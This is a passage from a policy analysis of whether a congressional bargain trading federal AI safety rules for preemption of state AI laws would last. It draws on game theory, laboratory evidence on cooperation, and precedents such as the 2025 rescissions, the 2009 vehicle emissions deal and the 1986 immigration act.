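Airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had set fares and routes and defended the old system. Some of the airlines that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt. New airlines appeared, and companies invested in route networks that made sense only without the old rules. Restoring regulation would have meant rebuilding an agency over the objections of much of the industry.

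Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment, meaning that political conditions make a policy hard to reverse even though the law allows it. They describe three ways to achieve it:

- A policy can strengthen its allies or weaken its opponents. Before Social Security, older Americans were not a powerful constituency. The program gave them benefits to defend and resources to organize with.
- A policy can change who belongs to the political community, for example through immigration law.
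- A policy can move decisions to a body that its supporters have more influence over, such as a sympathetic agency.

They also imagine a coalition that passes climate regulation and expects to lose power. It could create tradeable emissions permits so that interest groups with a stake in keeping the system would form.

AI safety rules have few natural defenders of this kind. Patashnik warns that laws tend to be fragile when their benefits are spread thinly and their costs fall heavily on a few. His example is public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease. Such rules may do a great deal of good without creating a broad coalition. Rules against AI catastrophes have the same problem, because when they work no catastrophe happens, and the companies that pay for them are among the richest in the world.

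The FRONTIER Act might create one constituency, licensed auditors, who would earn their living from its requirements. A developer that had built a compliance department might also want its competitors to bear the same cost. But this attachment is weak compared with an airline's investment in routes, because a developer could cancel an audit contract and save money at once.

Even large investments protect a law only partly. Ragusa expected the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies to have a good chance of surviving the Congress that began in 2025. Companies stood to lose billions, and 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal the energy tax credits prematurely. In July 2025 Congress ended the credits for electric cars and set early deadlines for wind and solar projects. Ragusa was right that wholesale repeal would be difficult, but the changes still hurt companies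 that had planned around the credits.

Delay makes a new law more vulnerable. Scheffler (2024) documents that several of the most important provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, have disappeared or shrunk, some before they took effect. He attributes this partly to trade-offs between enacting a law and entrenching it. Patashnik points out that some of the Act's main benefits arrived three or four years after passage, while people could see some of its costs immediately. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness because its requirement for outside assessors would start late, so opponents could attack it before anyone had a stake in it.

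The last protection is the number of veto points, the places where someone can stop a bill. An ordinary repeal has to get through a committee, the House, a Senate that usually requires 60 votes, and the president. But Congress has three shortcuts that need only a simple majority in the Senate. A budget reconciliation bill can change taxes and spending, a rescission bill can cancel money Congress has already approved, and a resolution under the Congressional Review Act can strike down a recent agency rule.

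All three threaten the safety half of the AI trade more than the preemption half, because the safety half consists largely of agency rules and funding. A preemption clause is part of a statute and costs the government almost nothing, so removing it would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. In 2017, Congress used reconciliation to cut the penalty for not having health insurance to $0, though the requirement to have insurance stayed in the statute. A future majority could try to cut the FRONTIER Act's fines the same way.

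### The rescissions of 2025

Annual spending bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so the minority party usually gets something for its support. In July 2025 Republicans used a smaller majority to take some of it back, canceling money that Congress had approved in bipartisan spending laws (States Newsroom, 2025). Trump had asked Congress to cancel 22 items totaling $9.4 billion, and Congress accepted 21 of them (American Action Forum, 2025). The package passed 51 to 48 in the Senate and 216 to 213 in the House (Fortune, 2025). It canceled about $9 billion, most of it for foreign aid and $1.1 billion of it for public broadcasting.

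The rescission was lawful, and it was the first Congress had enacted since 1992, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Pocket Rescissions and the Power of the Purse* (2025). Democrats who had voted for the spending laws had made a deal with people who could later undo part of it with fewer votes than it took to pass. The White House called the package a test case and said more would follow, according to the Associated Press's *Trump signs bill to cancel $9 billion in foreign aid* (2025).

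The next move did not require a vote. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who asks Congress to cancel funds may withhold them for 45 days of session while Congress decides. On August 28, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid that would expire on September 30. The 45 days ran until October 23, so the money would expire while Congress still had time to consider the request. This is called a pocket rescission.

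A federal district judge ordered the administration to commit $4 billion of the money before it expired. The remaining $900 million, for the United Nations and other international organizations, was not part of the case (Roll Call, 2025). On September 26 the Supreme Court blocked the order. The majority said the government had made a "sufficient showing" that the 1974 Act bars private organizations from suing to enforce spending laws (JURIST, *US Supreme Court lets Trump freeze $4 billion in foreign aid*, 2025). It also gave weight to the president's authority in foreign affairs. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in her dissent in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* that Congress had not acted on Trump's request, so the appropriation was still law.

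The Court did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, says they are not. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* states that the administration must release the money in time to spend it unless Congress agrees to cancel it. The White House budget office replies that the Act does not expressly forbid a request near the end of the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act*. Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the August request a "clear violation of the law", the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump’s $4.9 billion ‘pocket’ rescission play heightens shutdown drama in Congress*.

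On September 25, 2026, five days before the end of the fiscal year, Trump again canceled spending that Congress had approved, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (2026). Schneid (2026), in *What Is a 'Pocket Rescission'?*, reported that the cuts totaled $810 million and affected programs for immigrants, refugees, minority groups and children.

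The damage to trust showed in the autumn of 2025. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *2026 Appropriations Must Protect Against Further Partisan Cuts* (2025) warned negotiators to assume that the administration would repeat its tactics if it could. Common Dreams reported that, after the Court's order, Democratic negotiators worried that Trump would again refuse to spend whatever they agreed on. Their proposal to keep the government open would have restricted his power to withhold money. The two parties failed to agree, and the government shut down on October 1 for 43 days. The main dispute was over health insurance subsidies, so the rescissions probably made a deal harder to reach without being the reason it failed.

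The same tactic could seriously damage a testing agency. The $100 million a year that the June draft authorized for CAISI is about 2 percent of what Trump withheld in August 2025, and few members of Congress would risk a shutdown over it. A safety group that sued to release the money would face the same objection that private organizations cannot enforce spending laws. The foreign affairs argument would be weaker for a domestic agency, but a court would still have to act before September 30, when an annual appropriation expires.

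### The car emissions bargain of 2009

Vehicle pollution rules are a closer parallel to the AI trade, because carmakers also wanted one national standard and California also wanted stricter rules. Congress overrode state rules in 1967 but let California, which had regulated first, seek a waiver. According to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), the industry learned that it could tolerate two standards but not more. Other states later gained the right to copy California's rules.

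In the 2000s California set limits on greenhouse gases from cars, and more than a dozen states followed. Carmakers sued, and the Bush administration refused California a waiver. In May 2009 President Obama announced a settlement.

| | Gave | Got |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal government** | Tougher national standards and reconsideration of California's waiver, which it granted that June | A national climate policy for cars without a new statute |
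| **California** | A promise to accept cars that met the federal standard, through model year 2016 | Its waiver, and a national standard close to its own |
| **Carmakers** | Acceptance of a target of 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016, and an end to their lawsuits | One set of requirements for the whole country |

The parties kept this bargain for the years it covered, and the president who made it was in office for nearly all of them. In 2012 they extended it through model year 2025, with much stricter targets and a review halfway through. Then Trump won the 2016 election, and carmakers asked him to reopen the review.

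In 2018 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) declared the later standards too strict and proposed a freeze. California responded that it had promised to accept only the federal standards it had agreed to, not weaker ones. This condition was a sensible precaution, because a federal retreat would bring the state rules back. The EPA made it ineffective in 2019 by withdrawing California's waiver. The final federal rule in 2020 required improvements of about 1.5 percent a year, down from roughly 5 percent under the old one.

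Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW made a separate deal with California, while General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler supported the Trump administration in court. General Motors changed sides soon after Trump lost the 2020 election. The Biden administration restored the waiver in 2022, after tightening the federal standards.

In 2025 Congress joined in by using the Congressional Review Act to cancel California's waivers for two truck rules and for a rule that would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. The Senate voted 51 to 44 to cancel the car waiver even though GAO and the Senate parliamentarian had advised that the Act did not cover waivers. Three weeks after Trump signed the resolutions, Congress used a reconciliation bill to set the penalty for violating federal fuel economy standards at zero. The standards remained on the books, as the requirement to have health insurance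 did after Congress set its penalty at zero.

Most of these reversals happened without Congress. A new president appointed new people to the EPA, and they rewrote the rules. The carmakers, who had wanted certainty, got repeated changes and years of litigation. An AI company that wants one predictable standard should therefore care whether the federal rules last, even if it would prefer weaker ones.

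California was also better protected than the safety side would be under the FRONTIER Act. It kept its own rules and staff, and could enforce those rules again if the federal government pulled back. It still lost the waiver twice. The FRONTIER Act would preempt the state frontier laws directly, and they would stay preempted even if a later administration stopped enforcing the federal rules.

### What this means for each half of the AI trade

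A preemption clause can work for decades without another vote. Courts still apply the one Congress wrote for airlines in 1978. But an agency that tests AI models needs money every year, an administration willing to spend it, and experts who could earn far more at the companies they oversee. If each year has a 95 percent chance of adequate funding that the administration actually spends, the chance of ten such years in a row is only about 60 percent. Experts who leave for industry in a bad year may not come back when the budget recovers.

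The president's control over agencies adds to the risk. In the running example, suppose the safety rules have a 95 percent chance of avoiding repeal, but only a 60 percent chance of adequate funding and a 60 percent chance of serious enforcement if funded. Then p is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.34, and the safety side should refuse. Making repeal impossible would raise p only to 0.36. Raising the chances of funding and enforcement to 80 percent each would bring it to about 0.61. A safety negotiator should therefore put less effort into preventing repeal and more into securing funding and enforcement.

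Supporters of preemption also have to worry that courts will read the clause narrowly. Federal law preempts state rules "related to" fuel economy standards, and limits on carbon dioxide from cars are closely related to fuel economy because burning less fuel is the main way to emit less. In 2007, federal judges in Vermont and California nevertheless rejected carmakers' argument that this law blocked the state limits, partly because of California's special status under the Clean Air Act. An AI company could lose a similar argument over a state law on chatbots, even if complying meant retraining its models.

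The Constitution may also limit how a bargain can be undone. As Fu and Phillips-Robins note, the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from regulating a field unless a federal scheme regulates private actors there. If a later Congress repealed all the safety rules but kept the ban on state laws, opponents could challenge the ban. This protects the safety side only a little, because unfunded rules still formally regulate companies, and Congress can sometimes preempt state laws by giving companies a federal right to be free of them.

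A later Congress could also remove the preemption. Federal regulators had used preemption to shield national banks and their subsidiaries from state laws against predatory lending, and in 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress narrowed that protection in the Dodd-Frank Act. A serious AI accident could produce similar pressure. But an industry that loses preemption can ask for it again, and Congress sometimes acts quickly. In 2016, President Obama signed a bill overriding Vermont's law on labeling genetically modified food less than a month after the law took effect. Congress has not been as quick to help AI companies, and efforts to pass preemption for them failed in 2025 and 2026.

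Suppose r is the chance that preemption holds in a given year. The safety side's expected gain becomes 10p − 4r, and the preemption side's becomes 10r − 4p. With p at 0.5 and r at 0.95, the safety side gains 1.2 a year and the preemption side 7.5. If doubts about the courts and later Congresses cut r to 0.7, the safety side gains 2.2 and the preemption side 5. With p still at 0.5, the preemption side would refuse only if r fell below 0.2, whereas with r at 0.95, the safety side's gain would disappear if p fell to 0.38. The preemption side therefore has good reason to want a durable clause but can tolerate far more uncertainty than the safety side.

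## Repeated dealing: when a bargain holds without outside enforcement

AI safety rules would need money and enforcement every year, so the preemption side could break the bargain in any year. The safety side could respond by withdrawing its own half. If each side expects the other to respond to a breach this way, and cares enough about what it would lose, the bargain can be self-enforcing, meaning that each side always does better by keeping it than by breaking it. According to Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), a party stops cooperating if and only if the gain from stopping now exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing.

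### How much the future has to count

In the running example, a side that keeps the deal gets 6 a year. A side that breaks it gets 10 this year, because the other side has already delivered, and 0 every year after that, because the other side stops delivering. Let d be the weight a side puts on next year compared with this year. If d is 0.9, a gain of 6 next year is worth 5.4 now.

Keeping the deal is worth 6 + 6d + 6d² + ... = 6/(1 − d), and breaking it is worth 10, so keeping it is at least as good when d is at least 0.4. For any benefit b and cost c, the condition is (b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ b, which simplifies to d ≥ c/b. The delivery probability p had the same threshold earlier, but p is the chance that the other side delivers, while d is how much a side tempted to cheat cares about later years.

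The weight d depends on patience and on the chance that the same parties will meet again over the same issue. Suppose each side values a gain next year at 0.95 of the same gain this year. If the chance of meeting again is 0.5, d is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and the deal can hold. If the chance is 0.4, d is 0.38 and the deal fails, even though both sides are as patient as before.

This assumes that the injured side would never deal again, which is hard to believe because it would also lose 6 a year by refusing. If it suspended dealing for only one year, the cheater would gain 4 now and lose only 6 the next year, so d would have to be at least 0.67. With a two-year suspension, the threshold would be about 0.46.

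A bigger problem for the AI trade is that the safety side may not be able to withdraw its half. Once Congress has enacted preemption with no end date, removing it takes a new statute. Suppose the preemption side would still get a benefit of k a year after breaking the deal. The condition becomes d ≥ 4/(10 − k), so d must be at least 0.57 if k is 3 and at least 0.8 if k is 5. If k is more than 6, no amount of patience can sustain the deal, because the preemption side would do better after a breach than it did under the deal. The safety side would then have to retaliate elsewhere, for instance by withholding votes on other bills or campaigning for state laws that the preemption clause allows.

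### Relational contracts

Businesses also make promises that no court could enforce. An employer may promise a bonus for good work, though nobody could prove to a judge how good the work was. Economists call this a relational contract because the parties keep it for the sake of their future relationship.

Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, found that the best of these contracts can often use the same simple terms every year, but that the need for self-enforcement limits how much anyone can promise. In the running example, with d at 0.475, the preemption side can credibly promise safety rules that cost it up to 4.75 a year. If the safety side bargained for rules costing 5, the preemption side would have no reason to keep its promise.

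It is hard to judge what someone can credibly promise without knowing their outside option, meaning what they would get without the relationship. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac 2012) studies a case where only the employer-like party knows its own outside option. If that party has the bargaining power, it wants to understate its outside option to make its promises look safer, and then renege. If the other side has the bargaining power, the employer-like party wants to exaggerate its outside option to get better terms. The preemption side has an outside option in executive action against state laws, and it probably knows more than the safety side about how far the administration will go. It has more reason to exaggerate after losing both chambers in the midterms.

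Watson (2021) points out in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that almost all contracts combine self-enforcement with outside enforcement. The AI trade would too, but the safety side would rely on self-enforcement much more than the preemption side, because no court would make Congress fund the safety rules.

### Parties that alternate in office

So far both sides have been able to act every year, but in politics one party may control policy for years while the other waits. Alesina's *Macroeconomic Policy in a Two-party System as a Repeated Game* considers two parties with different goals for inflation and unemployment. If each does what it likes in office, the economy swings with elections. Both can do better by moderating their policies, and the prospect of future dealings can keep them moderate.

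In *Political Compromise*, Acemoglu (2022) analyzes a related model in which voters punish a party that breaks the bargain. Suppose most voters want policy at 0, party A wants 3 and party B wants −2, and a party's loss is the square of its distance from the actual policy. Voters keep electing A as long as it governs at 0, where it loses 9 a term. If A switches to 3, it loses nothing that term, but voters then elect B forever, and A loses 25 a term. A therefore stays at 0 if its discount factor d is at least 9/25, or 0.36. If B wanted −1, the threshold would be 9/16, or about 0.56, so a more extreme rival makes A easier to discipline. Voters are unlikely to enforce the AI trade this way, since few would notice whether Congress had funded a testing agency.

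*A Theory of Political Compromise* (Dixit, Grossman and Gul, 1998) leaves out voters and models two parties whose strength varies over time. The party in power divides a fixed pie between them. The published version, *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), reports that a party's share under the best self-enforcing arrangement depends partly on whether it was even stronger earlier in its current spell in power. It also finds that supermajority requirements, which are meant to restrain the majority, can reduce compromise. One plausible reason is that a party with less to fear from losing power has less reason to share it. In the AI trade, the Senate's 60-vote threshold would protect preemption from repeal, but it would also protect preemption's supporters from punishment if they underfunded the safety rules.

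Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, found that compromise is harder to sustain when the same party is likely to stay in power, even though that party can expect to be around to collect the rewards. In their model, several groups produce goods and the group in power divides the output. The more likely that group is to keep power, the smaller the set of fully efficient arrangements that can hold.

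To see why in the running example, suppose each round is one two-year Congress and the side in power can set both halves of policy. While the deal lasts, each side gets 6 a round. If the side in power breaks it, the deal ends, and from then on whichever side has power gets 10 a round and the other gets −4.

| Chance that the side in power keeps it next round | Lowest d at which the deal holds |
|---|---|
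| 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

A side that is sure to stay in power can take 10 every round without consequences, but a side with an even chance of losing power may soon be getting −4. The deal yields 6 whoever is in power, so turnover makes cheating less attractive without making the deal worth less.

This result is consistent with the earlier finding that a lower chance of meeting again weakens a deal. A party that loses an election still benefits from the deal and may return to power, while a faction that drops out of the issue altogether loses its reason to care about the deal.

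The result depends on a party being able to benefit while out of office. Acemoglu and colleagues note that standard models of political accountability reach the opposite conclusion because they assume politicians can be rewarded only while in office. AI companies and safety groups fit the newer model better because they benefit from a policy whoever governs, while a member of Congress who wants credit for a law fits the standard models. In *The Dictator and the Parties*, which models two parties taking turns to govern a country that depends on exporting a commodity, Astorga (2001) also found that low odds of re-election undermine cooperation.

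The model also assumes that the side in power can't influence turnover. In practice that side may be able to entrench itself, and Acemoglu warns that a longer horizon is not a good thing in a ruler who can manipulate the system to stay in power. An AI faction could similarly entrench itself by spending the profits from preemption on elections.

Finally, a government may be able to bind its successors. *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise* finds that competition helps parties restrain their spending if they cannot borrow, but can make a compromise unsustainable if they can issue debt. A preemption clause resembles debt because the next majority inherits it. Control of Congress changes often, which should help sustain a bargain over policies that each new majority can easily change. It helps less with preemption, and the two sides of the AI trade don't match the two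 parties anyway.

### What happens in the laboratory

A deal can hold when d ≥ c/b, but it may not. If each side expects the other to withhold, both will withhold, however patient they are. Researchers have therefore tested repeated prisoner's dilemmas with real people, usually students playing for money. After each round, a computer decides at random whether the game continues. The players know the probability of continuing, which serves as d.

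*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. It estimated how often subjects would cooperate in the first round when payoffs were slightly more favorable to cooperation than in the running example.

| Games played | Continuation chance 0.105 | Continuation chance 0.5 | Continuation chance 0.895 |
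|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

At first, the chance that the game would continue made little difference to whether subjects cooperated. With practice, they learned to cooperate when the game was likely to continue and to stop when it wasn't. This makes the theory harder to apply to a bargain over AI, because the factions will not get to practice it fifteen times. Experienced legislators have made many other deals, which may help, but nobody knows how much of that experience carries over.

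In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University undergraduates play between 23 and 77 repeated games each. In one version, the payoffs gave the same threshold as the running example, 0.4. Subjects cooperated in only 19 percent of first rounds when the continuation chance was 0.5, although that was above the threshold, and in 61 percent when it was 0.75.

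A likely reason is that cooperating first is risky when you aren't sure what the other player will do. In the running example, suppose one side thinks the other is equally likely to keep the deal or withhold from the start. If it cooperates, it has an even chance of getting 6/(1 − d) and an even chance of losing 4 before it gives up. If it withholds, it has an even chance of getting 10. Cooperating is better only if d is at least 0.57. With patience at 0.95, the chance of meeting again would have to be at least about 0.6, compared with 0.42 for the simple test.

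At d = 0.475, a side should cooperate only if it is at least 74 percent sure that the other side will. Two factions with a history of fighting each other could easily be less sure than that, and the deal would then fail even though both would gain from keeping it.

The pooled data support the stricter threshold. By the seventh game, subjects cooperated in 56 percent of first rounds when the continuation chance was above the threshold and in 16 percent when it was below. But cooperation was still far from reliable above the threshold, and in some versions most subjects defected.

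The experiments also support the theory's account of why people cooperate. In Dal Bó, *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, subjects cooperated more in open-ended games than in games of the same expected length with a known last round. Most subjects' choices fit one of three strategies: always withhold, cooperate until the other player withholds and then never again, or copy the other player's last move. In the pooled data, subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their previous partner had cooperated at the start. Members of Congress whose last bipartisan spending deal ended in the 2025 rescissions have had the opposite experience.

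### Will the same parties meet again?

A deal can survive ordinary turnover in Congress. Suppose two negotiators each have a 90 percent chance of returning to the next Congress. The chance that both return is 81 percent over two years, or about 90 percent a year. Multiplying that by a patience of 0.95 gives a d of about 0.86, well above both thresholds. The deal is at greater risk when a negotiator knows when they will leave. A retiring member, or a president in his last year, has no later rounds to protect unless he cares about his party or his reputation.

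Parties, companies and advocacy groups last longer than members of Congress, so they make better partners for a repeated deal. They may still lose their influence over the issue, as Leicht expects both AI factions to do. He worries that other groups might stop inviting safety advocates to coordination calls to avoid drawing the attention of a hostile super PAC.

Suppose each faction independently has a 70 percent chance of keeping its influence for another year. The chance that both do is 49 percent, so d is about 0.47, and the deal passes the simple test but not the stricter one. If each has a 60 percent chance, d is 0.34 and the deal fails both tests.

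Leicht gives declining influence as a reason to deal now, but it is also a reason not to rely on repeated dealing, because a faction that expects to be irrelevant in two years will want to take what it can before then. He does expect both factions to meet again in the Congress that begins in January 2027 to debate whatever the deal leaves out. That gives them some reason to keep the bargain, but one more meeting is a weak basis for a promise that has to last for years.

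### Breaches that nobody can prove

Each side also has to be able to tell when the other has cheated. Repeal of a law is easy to see, but it is much harder to tell whether an agency missed a deadline because officials wanted the rules to fail or because it couldn't hire enough engineers. An administration may prefer this uncertainty. Alesina and Cukierman show in *The Politics of Ambiguity* that politicians in office can prefer procedures that make their real aims hard for voters to work out.

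Suppose d is 0.475 and the preemption side considers quietly obstructing the rules for a year. Obstructing would save it 4. The future of the deal is worth 6 × 0.475/0.525, or about 5.4, but the preemption side loses that only if the safety side notices. It therefore comes out ahead by obstructing if the chance of discovery is below about 74 percent.

The safety side could treat every delay as a breach, but then it would sometimes end the deal over an honest failure. If that happened in one year out of five, d would effectively fall from 0.475 to 0.38, and the deal would fail. In a 2000 version of his paper on relational contracts, Levin found that when each party judges performance privately, self-enforcing agreements have some chance of breaking up even if everyone follows the agreed strategy. Better information reduces this problem. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi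 and Fréchette in which subjects cooperated more when they received more accurate signals of their partners' actions.

### When the stakes grow

The simple test assumes that every year is worth the same. In AI, both the profits from a frontier model and the harm it could do may grow quickly. Steady growth makes a deal easier to keep because the future is worth more than the present. If the stakes grow by 20 percent a year, the condition becomes 1.2 × d ≥ 0.4, so a deal with d = 0.38 passes.

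Growth also makes a late breach more rewarding than an early one. At 20 percent a year, the immediate gain from cheating rises from 4 in the first year to about 10 in the sixth. A side that intends to cheat eventually may do best to wait, so a few years of good behavior would be weak evidence that it will keep the deal when more is at stake.

The deal is most likely to break when the stakes are unusually high compared with what comes afterwards. Suppose companies are competing to release a model that could give the winner a lasting lead, and all the payoffs triple for that year only. Cheating then gains 12 instead of 4, but the future of the deal is still worth only 5.4 at d = 0.475, so both sides would break a deal they would have kept in an ordinary year.

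| Stakes in the critical year, compared with later years | Lowest d at which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| Same | 0.40 |
| 2 times | 0.57 |
| 3 times | 0.67 |
| 5 times | 0.77 |
| 10 times | 0.87 |

The deal may not last until the critical year. If both sides know it will collapse for good in year four, neither has a future to protect in year three, so both break it then. The same reasoning then applies to year two and year one. If they don't know when the critical year will come, the deal can survive for a while, but the chance each year that it will come reduces d. A 20 percent chance cuts d from 0.475 to 0.38, so the deal fails from the start. Someone who expects AI to transform research within two or three years would put the chance above 20 percent.

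One remedy is to give the side most able to cheat a larger reward later. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied agreements in which one party can commit to the current terms and the other can renege. He found that efficient agreements eventually shift to terms that are as good as possible for the party that can renege. In the AI trade, this would mean making preemption more valuable to companies after the critical year. With the stakes tripled and d at 0.475, the preemption side would need to expect about 13.3 a year from the deal afterwards, more than twice the original 6, which would probably be hard to arrange.

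The two sides could also agree to suspend the deal for the critical year and resume it afterwards. That might save the deal, but it would leave the most dangerous models without enforceable safety rules in the year they were released.

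## The order of delivery: one bill, two bills or small steps

Whichever side delivers first has to trust the other to follow. The two sides can change how much trust a bargain needs by changing the order of delivery. Congress can pass both halves in one bill, or pass one half now in exchange for a promise to pass the other later. The sides can also take turns, each delivering a small part and then waiting for the other to do the same.

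### Both halves in one bill

A single bill prevents either half from passing alone, which in the running example raises p from 0.41 to 0.51. The president can't separate the halves either, because he has to sign or veto the whole bill. (Congress once let presidents cancel individual spending items, but the Supreme Court struck that power down in *Clinton v. City of New York* in 1998.)

A single bill does not protect the safety rules from lost funding, weak enforcement or later amendment. If a court struck down the safety half, preemption could stay in force unless the bill specified that invalidating either half would invalidate both.

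A single bill also needs a majority that can accept both halves. The FRONTIER Act is an attempt to build one, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Neither half of the AI trade is likely to get 60 Senate votes on its own, so one bill is the natural starting point.

### The immigration act of 1986

Congress made a similar trade in a single bill, the Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986. People who wanted less illegal immigration got penalties for employers who hired unauthorized workers, and people who wanted to help unauthorized immigrants already in the country got a legalization program.

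The bargain took more than four years to pass. Senator Alan Simpson and Representative Romano Mazzoli introduced the first versions in March 1982, and the bill failed in two Congresses, according to Ballotpedia's *Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986*. The Senate passed a new version 69 to 30 in September 1985. In October 1986 the final bill passed the House 238 to 173 and the Senate 63 to 24, according to *What Is The Immigration Reform Act Of 1986*, and President Reagan signed it on November 6.

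Legalization worked quickly. Nearly 2.7 million people gained legal status, and their wages rose by as much as 15 percent within five years, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *IRCA in Retrospect*. A later Congress could not easily have taken that status back.

The employer penalties worked much less well. Employers only had to check that a worker's documents looked genuine, so forged papers were often enough, and some companies avoided the penalties by hiring through subcontractors. *Immigration Reform and Control Act 100 Stat. 3359 (1986)* points out that the Act's ban on a national identity card, meant to protect privacy, made the penalties harder to enforce. Congress also provided little money for enforcement. The unauthorized population eventually tripled.

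The Migration Policy Institute argues that the law was also badly designed, partly because it neglected the country's future demand for foreign workers. Better-funded penalties might have failed too. Still, the law divided the risk much as the AI trade would. One side got a lasting change that took effect once, while the other got rules that someone had to enforce every year.

The experience also made the next bargain harder to reach. Opponents of later legalization bills pointed to 1986 and demanded enforcement first. In 2013 the Senate passed another package of enforcement and legalization by 68 to 32, but the House never voted on it.

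### One half now for a promise of the other

In 2021 Democrats had two large bills, one for roads, bridges and other infrastructure and one, called Build Back Better, for social programs and climate policy. Moderates cared most about the first and progressives about the second. Combining them was not practical, because only the infrastructure bill had Republican support. It passed the Senate 69 to 30 on August 10, with 19 Republicans in favor.

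For weeks, House progressives refused to vote for the infrastructure bill until Build Back Better was ready. On November 5, most of them agreed to vote for it. A group of House moderates had promised in writing to vote for Build Back Better later that month if official cost estimates matched the White House's, and President Biden said he was confident of getting the Senate votes. The House passed the infrastructure bill 228 to 206, and Biden signed it on November 15.

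The House moderates kept their promise, and Build Back Better passed the House 220 to 213 on November 19. But the Senate was evenly divided, so any one Democrat there could block the bill. On December 19 Joe Manchin of West Virginia said he could not vote for it, which ended its chances. He had made no promise to the House progressives, and the infrastructure bill he had supported was already law.

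Holding out might not have worked. Manchin had said that delaying the infrastructure bill would not win his vote, and progressives might have ended up with neither bill. In August 2022 they got part of what they wanted when Manchin voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, which kept much of the climate spending but dropped child care, paid leave and the larger child tax credit.

This time Manchin delivered first. In return for his vote, Biden and the Democratic leaders of both chambers agreed to pass a bill by September 30 that would speed up permits for energy projects, including a gas pipeline through West Virginia. The Inflation Reduction Act passed the Senate by 51 to 50 on August 7, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie.

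The Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, attached the permitting bill to a spending bill that Congress had to pass. But the combined bill needed 60 votes, and many Republicans did not want to reward Manchin for the law he had just helped pass. More than 70 House Democrats also objected. On September 27 Manchin asked Schumer to remove the permitting bill. He tried again in December, and the Senate split 47 to 47.

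The Democratic leaders had promised a result that depended on people who had not agreed to it. Manchin eventually got his pipeline and some faster environmental reviews in the debt limit law of June 2023. By then Republicans controlled the House and wanted permitting changes themselves, so much of this came from a new bargain.

### A promised vote and a promised result

The deal that ended the 2025 shutdown involved a more modest promise. Democrats wanted Congress to extend health insurance subsidies that were due to expire at the end of the year. On November 9 John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, said he would schedule a vote on the Democrats' proposal "no later than the second week in December" (Office of Senator John Thune, 2025).

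Eight members of the Democratic caucus then helped Republicans reach 60 votes. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Democrats could choose the bill but that "passage is not guaranteed". House Speaker Mike Johnson had not agreed to hold a vote in that chamber, according to RISE Health's *Senate moves to end government shutdown without health care subsidy deal*.

Thune kept his promise, and on December 11 the Senate voted 51 to 48 for a three-year extension, nine votes short of the 60 it needed. Only four Republicans supported it, according to Axios' *Senate rejects rival Obamacare bills* (2025). The subsidies expired, and the resulting higher insurance costs for people contributed to lower enrollment in 2026, according to KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026).

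A Senate leader can promise a vote because he largely controls the schedule, but he usually can't promise a result, which depends on many other senators, the House and the president. A promise of a vote is therefore easy to keep and check, but it may be worth very little because the bill could still fail.

A promise of a vote is worth much more when a majority already supports the bill and a leader is keeping it off the floor. On January 8, 2026, the House passed a three-year extension of the Obamacare subsidies by 230 to 196, with 17 Republicans defying their leaders (Peller, Chang and Parkinson, 2026, *17 House Republicans vote with Democrats to extend Obamacare subsidies*). A promise of a vote from Johnson might have been nearly as good as a promise that the House would pass the bill. The Senate would still have been an obstacle, and Thune said there was "no appetite" for an extension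 there.

Suppose the safety side accepts preemption now in exchange for a promised vote on safety rules. If s is the chance that the promised bill becomes law, p is 0.51 × s, because once enacted, the rules would face the same risks as in a single bill. For p to reach 0.4, s has to be at least 0.78. If s is 0.3, p is only 0.15, even if the leader who promised the vote is honest.

The trade looks quite different if the safety rules pass first and Congress votes on preemption later. The preemption side would then expect to lose 4 × 0.51, or about 2 a year, from the rules. It should accept if preemption has at least a 0.2 chance of passing. If that chance is 0.5, each side would gain about 3 a year.

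So if the two halves must be in separate bills, the safety bill should go first. The preemption side would much prefer a single bill, which would give it about 8 a year. After watching Trahan reopen the ceiling in November, it may also estimate its chance of getting preemption later at below 0.2.

### Cutting the deal into small steps

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed a way to reduce the risk of going first. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first may find that the other keeps his money. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one small payment at a time.

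Suppose each side of the AI trade delivers its half of the deal in four equal parts. The side that receives a part gains 2.5 a year from it, and the side that delivers it loses 1. The safety side first delivers a quarter of the preemption, then the preemption side delivers a quarter of the safety rules, and so on. The table shows each side's yearly gain if the preemption side stops delivering at some point and the deal ends there.

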